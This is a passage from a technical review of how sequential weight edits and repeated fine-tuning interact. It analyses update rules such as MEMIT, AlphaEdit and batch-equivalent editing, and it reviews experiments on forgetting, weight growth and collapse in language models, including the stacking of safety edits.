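| Four hidden layers | 79.9% | 85.5% | 96.9% | 98.1% |
| Four hidden layers with shortcuts to the output | 91.1% | 94.9% | 96.6% | 98.1% |
| Four convolutional layers | 46.4% | 55.4% | 96.0% | 97.4% |

Accuracy fell with depth, largely because each projection changes only neighbouring variables, so information takes many steps to cross the network. Adding shortcuts from every hidden layer to the output recovered most of the lost accuracy. Results tended to vary more between runs with cyclic projections than with Douglas–Rachford. Bergmeister and colleagues attribute this to cyclic projections being more sensitive to the starting point, as the example with edits G and H would suggest. They describe the methods as heuristics in this setting, without general convergence guarantees.

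The evidence applies only partly to safety edits. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the method works because it splits the problem into pieces whose projections have simple formulas. Nobody has such a formula for the set of all weight settings that make a language model refuse to write malware.

### Edits that stop before reaching the constraint set

Fine-tuning usually runs for a set number of steps, which may leave the weights short of the constraint set. This can be an advantage when edits conflict. Take the requirements $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 1$, and suppose that each edit removes only a fraction $\eta$ of its current violation. The weight then cycles between

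$$\frac{1-\eta}{2-\eta} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{2-\eta}.$$

Full projections, with $\eta = 1$, cycle between 0 and 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, the cycle shrinks to between 0.474 and 0.526, close to the least-squares compromise of 0.5. In the stack where 99 edits require $x \le 0$ and the last requires $x \ge 1$, passes with $\eta = 0.01$ end at about 0.016 instead of 1. This is near the best compromise of 0.01, but it leaves the last edit almost entirely unmet.

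*Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (Jung, Cho and Yun, 2025) proves related results for linear classifiers that get a fixed number of gradient steps on each task. If some classifier separates the examples of every task, repeated training in cyclic or random order converges in direction to the classifier that training on all the tasks together would produce, whose boundary is as far as possible from the closest example. In cyclic order, the forgetting averaged over a cycle also goes to zero. If no classifier separates all the examples, cyclic training converges to the minimum of the joint loss. Short training on each task can therefore lead to a compromise between the tasks, which exact projections in a cycle don't guarantee. These results depend on the model being linear.

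### Edits that move each other's constraint sets

In a linear model, an edit's constraint set never moves. In the network with two weights, suppose both weights are 1, which satisfies an edit requiring an output of 1. If a later edit raises $w_1$ to 2, the output doubles although $w_2$ has not changed, and the value of $w_2$ that would satisfy the first edit falls from 1 to 0.5. The same thing happens in direct weight editing. The layers before the edited matrix compute the key for a prompt, so any change to those layers gives the prompt a new key, and the old equation no longer describes what the model does.

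The standard way to recover a linear problem is to assume that the weights stay near their starting values $w_0$. The output for a given prompt is then approximately

$$f(w) \approx f(w_0) + g^\top (w - w_0),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at $w_0$. The gradients take the place of the example inputs, and the formulas for projections, angles and forgetting apply again. This approximation is good for very wide networks, because so many weights share the work that each hardly has to move and the gradients barely change. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime. Evron and colleagues point out that any result for linear regression applies to deep networks in this regime, and they consider it reasonable there to assume that all the tasks have a common solution.

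A long stack of edits will probably make the approximation less accurate, even if each edit is small, because the error grows roughly with the square of the distance from $w_0$. If a thousand edits of equal length move the weights in perpendicular directions, the total distance is about 32 times that of one edit, and the error is about 1,000 times as large. If they all move the weights in the same direction, the error is about a million times as large. A developer can recompute the gradients before each new edit, but the new gradients describe the network only near its current weights, and the earlier edits' constraint sets will still have moved.

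Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) give direct evidence in *Reawakening knowledge* that gradients change in this way. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia language model on 25 news articles, repeating them in the same order. After four passes, they measured the similarity between different articles' gradients in one layer. The similarity between neighbouring articles' gradients depended on how recently the model had trained on those articles, and it was highest about half a cycle away from them. If the linear account held exactly, the similarity would have been the same throughout the cycle.

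### Language models trained in a repeating order

The main experiment by Yang and colleagues is one of the clearest tests of repeated passes on a language model. They trained a Pythia model with a billion parameters on 100 randomly chosen news articles, taking ten gradient steps on each article before moving to the next. They made five passes through the articles in the same order.

During the second pass, the loss on the first article rose, as expected, while the model trained on other articles. But it peaked at around the sixtieth article and then fell. By the time the first article came up again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass. The researchers call this anticipatory recovery. It disappeared when they shuffled the other articles in every pass.

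The articles had no systematic overlap, so the recovery seems to come from the repeated order itself. Yang and colleagues suggest that training makes the model represent neighbouring articles more similarly, so that an update for one also helps with the next. They reproduced the effect in a small simulation with a slowly learned representation and fast-adapting weights. Projection onto fixed sets has no counterpart to that slow learning.

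The effect increased sharply between 160 and 410 million parameters, and models trained from scratch needed at least eight layers to show it. Taking more gradient steps per article and using the Adam optimizer both strengthened it. Randomly masking some of the words weakened it but did not remove it. This matters because a developer who repeats a safety edit may well use slightly different prompts.

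In the billion-parameter model, a fixed order also gave a lower loss on the next article, averaging 1.03 from the second pass on, against 1.51 for shuffled order. The theory predicts that random order does better on average over the whole stack, which is a different measure, so this result doesn't contradict it. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares ordered and shuffled fine-tuning in six combinations of model and subject. In all six, ordered training ended with more performance lost and not regained. In five of the six, shuffling also raised the share of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts.

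When Yang and colleagues reduced the last layer's weights to three dimensions, the path formed a helix that made one turn per pass and gradually converged instead of settling into a limit cycle. The model approached a low loss on every article. These results fit the theory for compatible edits, since a model this large can memorise 100 short texts. They provide little evidence about what would happen if the texts contradicted one another.

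Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, came closer to testing incompatible requirements. They alternated between training Llama2-7B on safety examples and on a customer's data, 10 percent of which was harmful. They varied how many steps out of every 1,000 went to safety:

| Safety steps | Customer-data steps | Harmful score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 34.0 |
| 900 | 100 | 37.3 |
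| 700 | 300 | 42.2 |
| 500 | 500 | 46.0 |
| 300 | 700 | 46.4 |
| 100 | 900 | 48.4 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 51.6 |

Exact projections would reach both constraint sets in every round, however many steps each took. Here the number of steps determined the balance between the two datasets, as it does when edits stop early. Huang and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved from the end of one phase to the end of the next. This drift was smallest with 900 safety steps, the only split for which the gradient of the combined loss fell steadily to near zero. Adding a penalty for moving away from the previous phase's weights lowered the harmful score by up to 6.54 points and lowered accuracy on the customer's task by at most 0.43 points.

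None of these experiments shows a limit cycle, in which the weights saved after each phase would settle at a different point for each phase. Huang and colleagues report the distance between phases, but with few safety steps, the loss on the safety examples rose sharply during training. That looks more like drift towards the customer's data than a limit cycle.

A later edit can also restore an ability by accident. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), a model that handles images and text learned to identify birds, then to count objects, then to answer questions about medical images. Learning to count made it favour numbers in its answers, and it did worse on other tasks. The medical questions needed varied answers without numbers, and training on them partly reversed both changes. This was only one sequence of tasks. A developer who saw an old fix fail and then recover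 could mistake this kind of accidental recovery for a cycle.

### Prompts that stand in for a behaviour

A developer defines an edit with a limited set of prompts but wants the behaviour to hold on many more. The constraint set for those prompts therefore contains the weight settings the developer wants, along with many that pass on those prompts but fail on others. Projection makes this worse because it moves the weights only to the edge of the constraint set, and no further in towards settings that also handle the untested prompts.

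For this reason developers often test a patched model, collect its new failures and patch it again. Microsoft describes several rounds of this in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). An independent team attacked each candidate model, and its findings guided the next round of training. On the team's prompts, the finished models gave 75 percent fewer harmful responses on average than models without the safety training. This result compares only the start and the end, so it can't show whether some fixes were lost and later regained between rounds. The rounds also differ from a series of projections, because Microsoft mixed all its safety datasets for training, which is closer to fitting the edits jointly.

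*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated such rounds for four models. In each round, the system attacks the current model, tries different ways of training on the successful attacks, and accepts the version with the largest safety gain, provided it still follows instructions and does not refuse too many harmless requests. The training data can include examples from earlier rounds. Training never used X-Teaming, an attack spread over several turns of conversation, but the attack's average success rate across the four models fell from 86.01 to 31.45 percent. Much of the protection therefore extended beyond the attacks used in training.

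The acceptance rule changes what a conflict would look like. If the developer scores every round on the same validation prompts and requires an improvement each time, the model can never cycle back to earlier weights. When no candidate passes, ReSI keeps the current model and stops. A conflict could therefore cause an early stop, but so could a poor search for training methods. Zheng and colleagues also set the limits on lost abilities relative to the original model, which prevents small, individually acceptable losses from adding up unnoticed. The overall safety score may still improve while one kind of attack becomes easier.

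## Choosing an update rule that keeps earlier edits

Besides testing each new version of a model for damage to earlier edits, a developer can compute each edit so that it does less damage. This approach is easiest to analyse for direct weight editing, where every edit is a linear equation on one weight matrix. Researchers built these methods to replace facts, so they suit a safety edit only if the developer can express it as an input to that matrix and the output the matrix should return.

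### A layer as a memory

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network with two linear maps, and direct editing changes the second, $W_0$. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues treat this matrix as a memory that returns a value for each key. Edit $i$ is meant to make the key $k_i$ return a new value $v_i$ while old keys keep returning their old values.

Let the columns of $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values of all the edits, and let $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold a sample of keys and values from ordinary text. The method looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

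$$\lambda_1\|(W_0+\Delta)K - V\|^2 + \lambda_2\|(W_0+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The first term measures the violation of the edits and the second measures the disturbance to everything else. The original matrix already satisfies $W_0K_0 = V_0$, so the second term is just $\lambda_2\|\Delta K_0\|^2$. Write $R = V - W_0K$ for the residuals, the amounts by which the original outputs miss their targets. Setting the derivative to zero gives

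$$\Delta = \lambda_1 R K^\top\left(\lambda_1 KK^\top + \lambda_2 K_0K_0^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

MEMIT uses $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 15{,}000$ by default. As $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, the solution satisfies the edits exactly, as in the related methods ROME and EMMET. As $\lambda_2$ grows without limit, the solution can change the matrix only in directions that the preserved keys don't use, which is the idea behind AlphaEdit.

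### Three rules for the next edit

The formula handles all the edits in one batch. When edits arrive one at a time, the developer needs a rule that leads from the current matrix $W_{t-1}$ to the next one, $W_t$. Liu and colleagues compare three. With $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set to 1, each adds a term of the form

$$(\text{error})\; k_t^\top\,(\text{matrix})^{-1}$$

to the current weights:

| Rule | Error | Matrix to invert |
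|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | $r_t$ | $k_tk_t^\top + K_0K_0^\top$ |
| History-regularised | $r_t$ | $\sum_{i \le t} k_ik_i^\top + K_0K_0^\top$ |
| Batch-equivalent | $v_t - W_{t-1}k_t$ | $\sum_{i \le t} k_ik_i^\top + K_0K_0^\top$ |

The history-agnostic rule ignores earlier edits. It is a softened projection onto the newest constraint set, where distance is how much a change disturbs the preserved keys. The history-regularised rule adds a penalty for changing the output on any key from an earlier edit. The batch-equivalent rule gives the same result as solving for all the edits so far together, starting from the original model.

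The history-regularised and batch-equivalent rules invert the same matrix, so they can differ only in the error they correct. If the developer fixes every target in advance and measures $r_t$ on the current weights, the two rules are identical. They differ if $r_t$ measures the original model's error, because the update then ignores how earlier edits changed the output on the new key. They also differ if the method chooses each target relative to the current model's output, because the targets then change as the model changes.

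### Deriving the batch-equivalent rule

The derivation keeps two running sums:

$$A_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j} k_ik_i^\top + \lambda_2K_0K_0^\top, \qquad B_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j} r_ik_i^\top.$$

Here every residual $r_i = v_i - W_0k_i$ refers to the original weights. The batch solution for the first $j$ edits is $\Delta_j = B_jA_j^{-1}$, so $\Delta_jA_j = B_j$. A new edit with key $k$ and residual $r$ adds $\lambda_1kk^\top$ to $A_j$ and $\lambda_1rk^\top$ to $B_j$. Therefore

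$$\Delta_{j+1}A_{j+1} = \Delta_jA_j + \lambda_1rk^\top = \Delta_j\left(A_{j+1} - \lambda_1kk^\top\right) + \lambda_1rk^\top,$$

and multiplying by the inverse of $A_{j+1}$ gives

$$\Delta_{j+1} = \Delta_j + \lambda_1\,(r - \Delta_jk)\,k^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}.$$

The bracket is the error that the current model still makes on the new edit.

Inverting $A_{j+1}$ from scratch is slow. In LLaMA-3-8B it has 14,336 rows and as many columns. But it differs from $A_j$ by a single product $\lambda_1kk^\top$, and for such a change the Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury identity gives the new inverse in terms of the old one:

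$$A_{j+1}^{-1} = A_j^{-1} - \frac{\lambda_1A_j^{-1}kk^\top A_j^{-1}}{1 + \lambda_1k^\top A_j^{-1}k}.$$

Multiplying by $k^\top$ on the left simplifies this, and the update becomes

$$\Delta_{j+1} = \Delta_j + \lambda_1\,(r - \Delta_jk)\,\frac{k^\top A_j^{-1}}{1 + \lambda_1k^\top A_j^{-1}k}.$$

The inverse $A_j^{-1}$ is small in directions that earlier edits and ordinary text use heavily, so the new edit changes the weights mainly in other directions.

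For each edited layer of LLaMA-3-8B, the developer has to store about 0.8 gigabytes for $A_j^{-1}$ and 0.2 gigabytes for the original weights, regardless of the number of edits. But rounding errors build up because each inverse is computed from the previous one. On one benchmark of 10,000 edits, these errors reduced the success rate to 81.2 percent, compared with 91.3 percent for the batch solution. Keeping $A_j$ and $B_j$ and recomputing the weights from $W_0$ each time avoided this loss, but each recomputation required a full inversion.

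### Two keys at an angle

In a simple example, a layer has two weights, both zero, and one output. Edit 1 has the key $(1, 0)$ and the target 1. Edit 2 has the key $(\cos a, \sin a)$ and the target 0. For now, the penalty for disturbing ordinary text is assumed to be negligible.

Edit 1 moves the weights to $(1, 0)$. The output for edit 2's key is now $\cos a$, and it should be 0. The history-agnostic rule subtracts $\cos a$ times the new key, which gives

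$$w = (\sin^2 a,\; -\sin a\cos a).$$

Edit 2 holds, but the output for edit 1 has fallen from 1 to $\sin^2 a$, which is 0.75 when $a$ is 60 degrees and 0.03 when $a$ is 10 degrees.

The batch-equivalent rule instead moves the weights at a right angle to edit 1's key, to $(1, -\cos a/\sin a)$. Both edits then hold exactly, but the weights have length $1/\sin a$, as in the earlier example of a distant feasible set. The history-regularised rule does the same if it measures the residual on the current weights. If it uses the original weights, the residual is zero, because the original model already returned 0 for edit 2's key. The rule then makes no correction, so the output for that key stays at $\cos a$ and edit 2 fails its test.

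Now suppose that preserving ordinary text adds a penalty of 0.1 times the squared length of the weights. The joint solution can no longer use large weights freely, and it becomes a compromise:

| Angle between keys | Edit 1 after the history-agnostic rule (target 1) | Length of weights that satisfy both | Penalised joint solve, edit 1 (target 1) | Penalised joint solve, edit 2 (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
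| 90° | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 30° | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 10° | 0.03 | 5.8 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

At 10 degrees the penalised solution returns about a half for both keys and satisfies neither edit. So when two edits have nearly parallel keys but different targets, either one edit is forgotten or the weights become large. Adding more weights doesn't help if the angle between the keys stays the same, because the shortest exact solution always lies in the plane of the two keys.

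The opposed targets cause the problem. If both edits had the target 1 and were 10 degrees apart, weights of length 1.004 would satisfy them. A run of similar refusals is therefore much easier to stack than a refusal followed by permission for a closely related question.

### How fast the weights can grow

Large weights matter because they disturb everything else that passes through the layer. Liu and colleagues prove these upper bounds on the size of the weight matrix after $t$ edits, where $\|W\|$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

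$$\begin{aligned}
\text{history-agnostic:}\quad & \|W_0\| + \frac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,t\\
\text{history-regularised:}\quad & \|W_0\| + \frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}\,(1+\ln t)\\
\text{batch-equivalent:}\quad & \|W_0\| + \frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}
\end{aligned}$$

Keys have length at most $C_k$, and residuals have length at most $C_r$. The smallest eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^\top$ is $\lambda_{\min}$, and $\alpha$ is a lower bound on how strongly the keys cover each direction on average.

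A history-agnostic update has length at most $C_r/(2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}})$, so $t$ updates change the weights by at most $t$ times that. In the history-regularised rule, the matrix to invert grows in proportion to the number of edits, so edit number $s$ moves the weights by at most $C_rC_k/(s\alpha)$. Summing these gives a bound on the total change that grows logarithmically with $t$. The batch-equivalent bound covers the whole change at once. The residuals and the keys each contribute a factor of $\sqrt{t}$ and the inverse contributes $1/t$, so the bound doesn't depend on the number of edits.

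The paper shows that the bounds are tight in an example with a single weight, keys that always equal 1 and residuals of constant size $r$. With $\lambda_{\min} = 1$, the history-agnostic rule adds $r/2$ each time, the history-regularised rule adds $r/(t+1)$, and the batch-equivalent weight levels off near $r$. These results are not fully comparable because the residuals have different baselines. Under the first two rules, the residual is relative to the current model's output, so the target rises with every edit. Under the batch-equivalent rule, it is relative to the original model's output, so the target stays fixed at $r$ above that output.

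With fixed targets, the length of the weights cannot grow linearly with the number of edits, even under plain projection. Projecting onto an edit with a key $k$ of length 1 and a target $v$ changes the squared length of the weights from $\|w\|^2$ to $\|w\|^2 - (k^\top w)^2 + v^2$. If the weights start at zero and no target exceeds $C$ in magnitude, their length after $t$ edits is at most $C\sqrt{t}$, whether or not the edits are compatible. Part of the advantage of the batch-equivalent rule therefore seems to come from fixing the targets on the original model.

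The constant bound also applies only after many edits. Its proof requires the edits' keys to cover every input direction, which 10,000 keys can't do in a layer with 14,336 input directions. Until they do, the preserved keys limit the total change to at most $C_r\sqrt{t}/(2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}})$, and perpendicular keys do produce growth proportional to $\sqrt{t}$. The measured weights fit this growth better than a constant. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, their size rose from 170 after 1,000 batch-equivalent edits to 212 after 10,000.

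All the bounds can fail near collapse because they treat $C_k$ and $C_r$ as constants. Liu and colleagues note that keys and residuals can grow with the weights. If the residual is proportional to the size of the weights, each edit can multiply that size by a fixed factor, making growth exponential. *AdaEdit* (Li and Chu, 2025) reports such a jump with MEMIT on Llama-2 7B. The size of the edited matrix rose from 116.6 to 121.7 over the first 100 edits and then reached 6,307 by edit 500, so slow growth over the first hundred edits is weak evidence about the next few hundred.

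Protecting earlier edits also protects a model's general abilities. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) attribute this to a smaller total weight change. They prove that if successive updates never point against each other, the total change is smaller when the rule protects earlier keys. They also tested two alternatives, doubling MEMIT's preservation penalty and protecting random keys. Both limited the weight change somewhat but weakened the edits, so the gain depends on protecting the keys that earlier edits used. The theorem does not cover edits that oppose each other, as a refusal edit and a later correction for over-refusal often would.

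### AlphaEdit and the null space

AlphaEdit replaces the penalty for disturbing ordinary text with a hard constraint. It multiplies each change $\Delta$ by a matrix $P$ that projects onto the null space, the set of directions perpendicular to all the preserved keys $K_0$. Because $PK_0 = 0$, the edit $\Delta P$ leaves the outputs for those keys unchanged, and so does any sum of such edits.

To build $P$, the method computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ and keeps the ones with eigenvalues near zero. The developer has to store $P$, which is as large as $A_j$. The solution for a single new edit with key $k$ removes the fraction

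$$\frac{k^\top Pk}{\lambda + k^\top Pk}$$

of its error, where $\lambda$ is a small penalty on the size of the change, usually set to 10. If most of the key lies in protected directions, $k^\top Pk$ is small and the edit hardly takes effect. This could be a problem for a refusal that has to distinguish a harmful request from ordinary prompts with very similar keys.

The preservation guarantee fails because the null space is only approximate. Liu, Liu and Li point out that $K_0K_0^\top$ usually has no zero eigenvalues, so the exact null space contains only zero. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues below a threshold, such as 0.02, as zero, which means each edit slightly changes the outputs it is supposed to preserve. With that threshold, this change, $\|\Delta K_0\|$, can be up to $\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 0.14, times the size of the total weight change, so it can keep growing as edits accumulate.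 Over 2,000 edits, it was often larger than MEMIT's. The projector also comes from a finite sample of keys, so it doesn't protect text that the sample doesn't represent (*FedAlphaEdit*, 2026).

The null space of $K_0$ doesn't protect earlier edits either. AlphaEdit's sequential version protects them with a penalty, as the history-regularised rule does. According to *EvoEdit* (2025), this penalty grows with the number of edits and increasingly restricts new ones. *EvoEdit* instead updates the projector after each edit so that it also protects the keys of earlier edits. In the two-key example, protecting edit 1's key leaves only the perpendicular direction free, so edit 2 must use weights of length $1/\sin a$. Hard protection thus always settles the choice in favour of large weights. It also uses up one free direction for each independent key, until none remains.

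BetaEdit restores the penalty on disturbing ordinary text, because the projector alone doesn't fully prevent such disturbance, and extends the projector to cover earlier edits. It saves computation by updating the projector only about every 1,000 edits. When an edit conflicts with preserved knowledge, *AlphaEdit+* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) instead loosens the null-space constraint, which makes the edit easier but weakens the protection.

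### Lifelong normalisation

Another family of methods adjusts each new edit using statistics from all the previous ones, without storing earlier keys. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this lifelong normalisation and tries to explain why it works.

For each edit, the method takes the key $h$ and the gradient $g$ of the edit's loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient shows which way the output should move. The method keeps a running mean $m$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of these gradients over all edits so far, and normalises each new gradient:

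$$\tilde g = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(g - m).$$

Subtracting the mean removes the part that all edits have in common. Multiplying by $\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which statisticians call whitening, evens out the variation between directions. The method then finds the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\|\Delta H - G\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where $H$ holds the new keys and $G$ holds the normalised gradients with their signs reversed and a scale factor applied. This is ridge regression, which fits the targets while penalising large changes.

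The proof splits each gradient into the true mean, which all edits share, and a remainder specific to the edit. The running mean becomes more accurate as edits accumulate, so subtracting it removes more of the shared part. Whitening and the ridge penalty bound the average size of the specific part. The expected overlap between two updates then depends on how strongly their specific directions correlate, and for unrelated edits it tends to zero. Ma and colleagues describe a loop in which small updates keep the gradient statistics stable, which makes them easier to estimate, and good estimates keep the updates small. Early edits can therefore help later ones. Ma and colleagues' method, StableEdit, strengthens this loop by running a few warm-up edits first and using the full covariance instead of separate variances.

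The theorems assume that the drift in the gradients' true mean and covariance shrinks faster than $1/t$, but they prove only that each update has bounded size, which allows the drift to continue at a constant rate. As a check, Ma and colleagues track how much the running estimates change between steps and find that the changes shrink quickly. This is weak support for the assumption, because a running average changes less with every new sample even if the true mean keeps moving.

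The proof also assumes that all edits come from one distribution. A series of safety edits that moves from malware to privacy to self-harm breaks that assumption. The normalisation may also subtract the change the developer wants if most edits are refusals that need the same shift in the output.

Near-zero overlap also doesn't guarantee that a later edit preserves an earlier one's output. Suppose edit 1 adds the change $a_1b_1^\top$ and edit 2 adds $a_2b_2^\top$. Their overlap is $(a_1^\top a_2)(b_1^\top b_2)$, which is zero if $a_1$ and $a_2$ are perpendicular. But edit 2 still changes the output for edit 1's key $k_1$ by $a_2(b_2^\top k_1)$, which is perpendicular to the change edit 1 made. This may be harmless for a requirement with some slack, such as a refusal score above a threshold, but it violates a requirement for an exact output.

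### Filtering an update after computing it

A developer can also leave the editing method alone and filter what it produces. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, base such a filter, REVIVE, on the structure of the original matrix. The singular value decomposition writes that matrix as

$$W_0 = \sum_i \sigma_iu_iv_i^\top,$$

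a sum of separate channels. Channel $i$ detects how much of the direction $v_i$ the input contains, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along $u_i$. The channels with the largest singular values seem to carry much of the model's general ability. When the researchers kept only enough of them to make up 5 percent of the total of the singular values, the model retained about 63 percent of its performance on general language tasks. Random changes of equal size also did the most harm in these channels.

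REVIVE writes each update in terms of the same directions,

$$\Delta = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,$$

and picks the smallest number $q$ of leading channels whose singular values make up a chosen share of the total. It then sets $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero whenever $i \le q$ or $j \le q$. The developer has to store the original singular vectors for each edited matrix, but no text sample and no record of earlier edits.

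The filter guarantees that an input along any protected direction $v_i$ still produces exactly $\sigma_iu_i$, however many filtered edits the developer adds. But earlier edits all lie in the unprotected part, where later ones can overwrite them, so REVIVE relies on the base method to protect them. Edits can also make the unprotected channels so strong that the original leading ones no longer dominate. The base method computes its update to reach the target before filtering, so the filtered edit may fall short. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of protected channels is empirical and that they studied only feed-forward layers.

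Other filters remove different parts. RECT sets the smallest entries of an update to zero. Li and Chu's AdaEdit keeps the update's strongest singular components and makes them sparser, after finding that about 80 percent of the entries in MEMIT's updates could go without hurting the edits. SPHERE, from Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, multiplies the update by

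$$I - \alpha UU^\top,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the principal input directions of the weights. With $\alpha = 1$ it removes those components completely, and with a smaller $\alpha$ it only weakens them. SPHERE aims to keep the rows of the matrix evenly spread in direction. The supporting theorem says that a large change in this spread implies a certain amount of damage to old outputs, assuming orthonormal inputs and small weight changes. It doesn't say that an unchanged spread implies no damage.

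*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* proves that filtering a method's updates without enlarging them preserves the method's growth bound. For history-agnostic updates, worst-case growth therefore remains linear in the number of edits. Filtering can still greatly reduce growth in practice. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, one matrix in GPT-J had grown from a size of 106 to 20,947 without the REVIVE filter and to 163 with it.

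Shrinking each update reduces forgetting by leaving part of the new edit undone. In the two-key example at 60 degrees, halving edit 2's update leaves edit 1 at 0.875 instead of 0.75, but edit 2 then returns 0.25 instead of 0.

### Edits across several layers

Most of these methods edit several layers, typically layers 4 to 8 in LLaMA-3-8B. Editing one layer changes the keys in later layers, so after an edit to layer 4, the sums $A_j$ and $B_j$ stored for layer 5 are computed from keys that the model no longer produces. The batch-equivalent guarantee therefore holds only for a single layer, or for several layers whose keys and targets all come from the original model and stay fixed.

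Liu and colleagues tested their rule with MEMIT's usual way of spreading edits over layers, which breaks this condition. When they computed the targets on the original model, the rule did slightly worse than batch editing, with 89.7 percent success against 92.1 percent on one benchmark. Computing each target on the current model raised the rule's success to 93.8 percent. Targets computed on the current model reflect changes in the earlier layers, and here that benefit outweighed the loss of exact equivalence.

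AlphaEdit has a similar weakness because its null space is approximate. An edit in layer 4 changes that layer's outputs for the preserved text, and the change passes on to layer 5, whose projector is based on the old keys. If the null space were exact, layer 4's outputs for that text and the keys in layer 5 would stay the same. REVIVE's guarantee still holds for each matrix separately, but it doesn't ensure that the same inputs will reach that matrix.

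Mixing kinds of edit makes this worse. A round of preference fine-tuning may change every layer, making all the stored keys out of date. The developer would then have to run the earlier edits' prompts through the new model and rebuild $A_j$ from the new keys. That requires keeping the prompts, since nobody can recover individual keys from their sum.

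## How many edits models have survived

In 2024, researchers found that language models broke down after a few hundred to a few thousand factual edits. *Model editing at scale leads to gradual and catastrophic forgetting*, by Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, describes two stages. The model first loses earlier edits and other abilities slowly, then loses nearly everything within a short run of further edits. Gu and colleagues reported that year that edits can make the intended change and still damage a model's reasoning, language inference and question answering.

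By November 2026, the best methods kept over 90 percent of 10,000 edits applied one at a time, and about 70 percent of 500,000 applied in groups of 100. Other researchers still found that editing ruined models within 100 edits. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in methods and tests.

### Ten thousand edits, one at a time

Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits, one at a time, to each of several models. The edits came from the standard datasets CounterFact, which replaces true facts with false ones, and ZsRE, a set of questions and answers. After about 2,000 CounterFact edits with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, LLaMA3-8B had lost the edits and could no longer classify the sentiment of a sentence. When MEMIT also protected the keys of earlier edits, it lasted until about 6,000 edits.

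Short tests gave little warning of these failures. On the same model and facts, the success rates were:

| Method | After 300 edits | After 6,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, with a new low-rank adapter for each edit | 0% | 0% |
| PMET, a refinement of MEMIT | 79.7% | 0% |
| RLEdit, which trains a second network to compute the updates | 88.0% | 0% |
| SimIE, which corrects MEMIT's updates to protect earlier edits | 98.8% | 0% |
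| HSE, which takes earlier keys into account | 99.3% | 64.6% |
| Batch-equivalent rule | 99.3% | 96.4% |

After 300 edits, SimIE was within half a point of the best methods, but by 6,000 it had lost everything.

The batch-equivalent rule declined slowly on Qwen3-8B with CounterFact:

| Edits | Success | Success on paraphrased prompts | Locality score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
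| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

The share of failed edits rose from 1.2 percent (about 12 of 1,000) to 8.7 percent (about 870 of 10,000). The rule gives the same result as solving for all the edits at once, so applying them in a different order would not fix the failures. The failures result from a compromise between making the edits and the penalty for changing how the model handles ordinary text.

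The two-point drop on MMLU may be noise. Every general benchmark score in the experiment is a multiple of 0.5 percent, which suggests about 200 questions per benchmark. With so few questions, the standard error of a single score is about three points. These tests would detect collapse but could easily miss a loss of a few points.

### What the locality score measures

The locality test apparently checks a model's answers to unrelated questions against reference answers from the dataset, which the original model often would not have given either. A score of 11.3 percent doesn't mean that the model changed its answers to 89 percent of those questions. In the same paper, GRACE and SERAC, which store edits outside the model and leave its weights frozen, score only 21.6 percent on LLaMA3-8B. They should score close to 100 if the test compared a model's answers with its own earlier ones.

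Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 ZsRE questions intended for testing locality to an unedited LLaMA3-8B. Its answers agreed in substance with the reference answers on only about 33 percent of the questions. Even on those, it matched the exact wording just 0.5 percent of the time.

A more forgiving score counts matching tokens (words or pieces of words), but it gives credit even when the model can't answer the question. The model is given the correct answer up to each token and has to predict the next one. After "Massachusetts", it is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. The unedited model scored 40.6 percent on the questions it could answer and 37.6 percent on those it couldn't, so the score barely distinguishes the two groups.

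Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, the locality score on Qwen3-8B fell from 11.3 to 8.8, a loss of more than a fifth, while MMLU barely moved. General benchmarks therefore did not reveal a steady loss of unrelated facts. Liu and colleagues give no score for the unedited model, so the damage from the first 1,000 edits is unknown. The loss is not inevitable, since a batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit on LLaMA3-8B scored 20.8 after 10,000 edits, close to the 21.6 of the methods with frozen weights.

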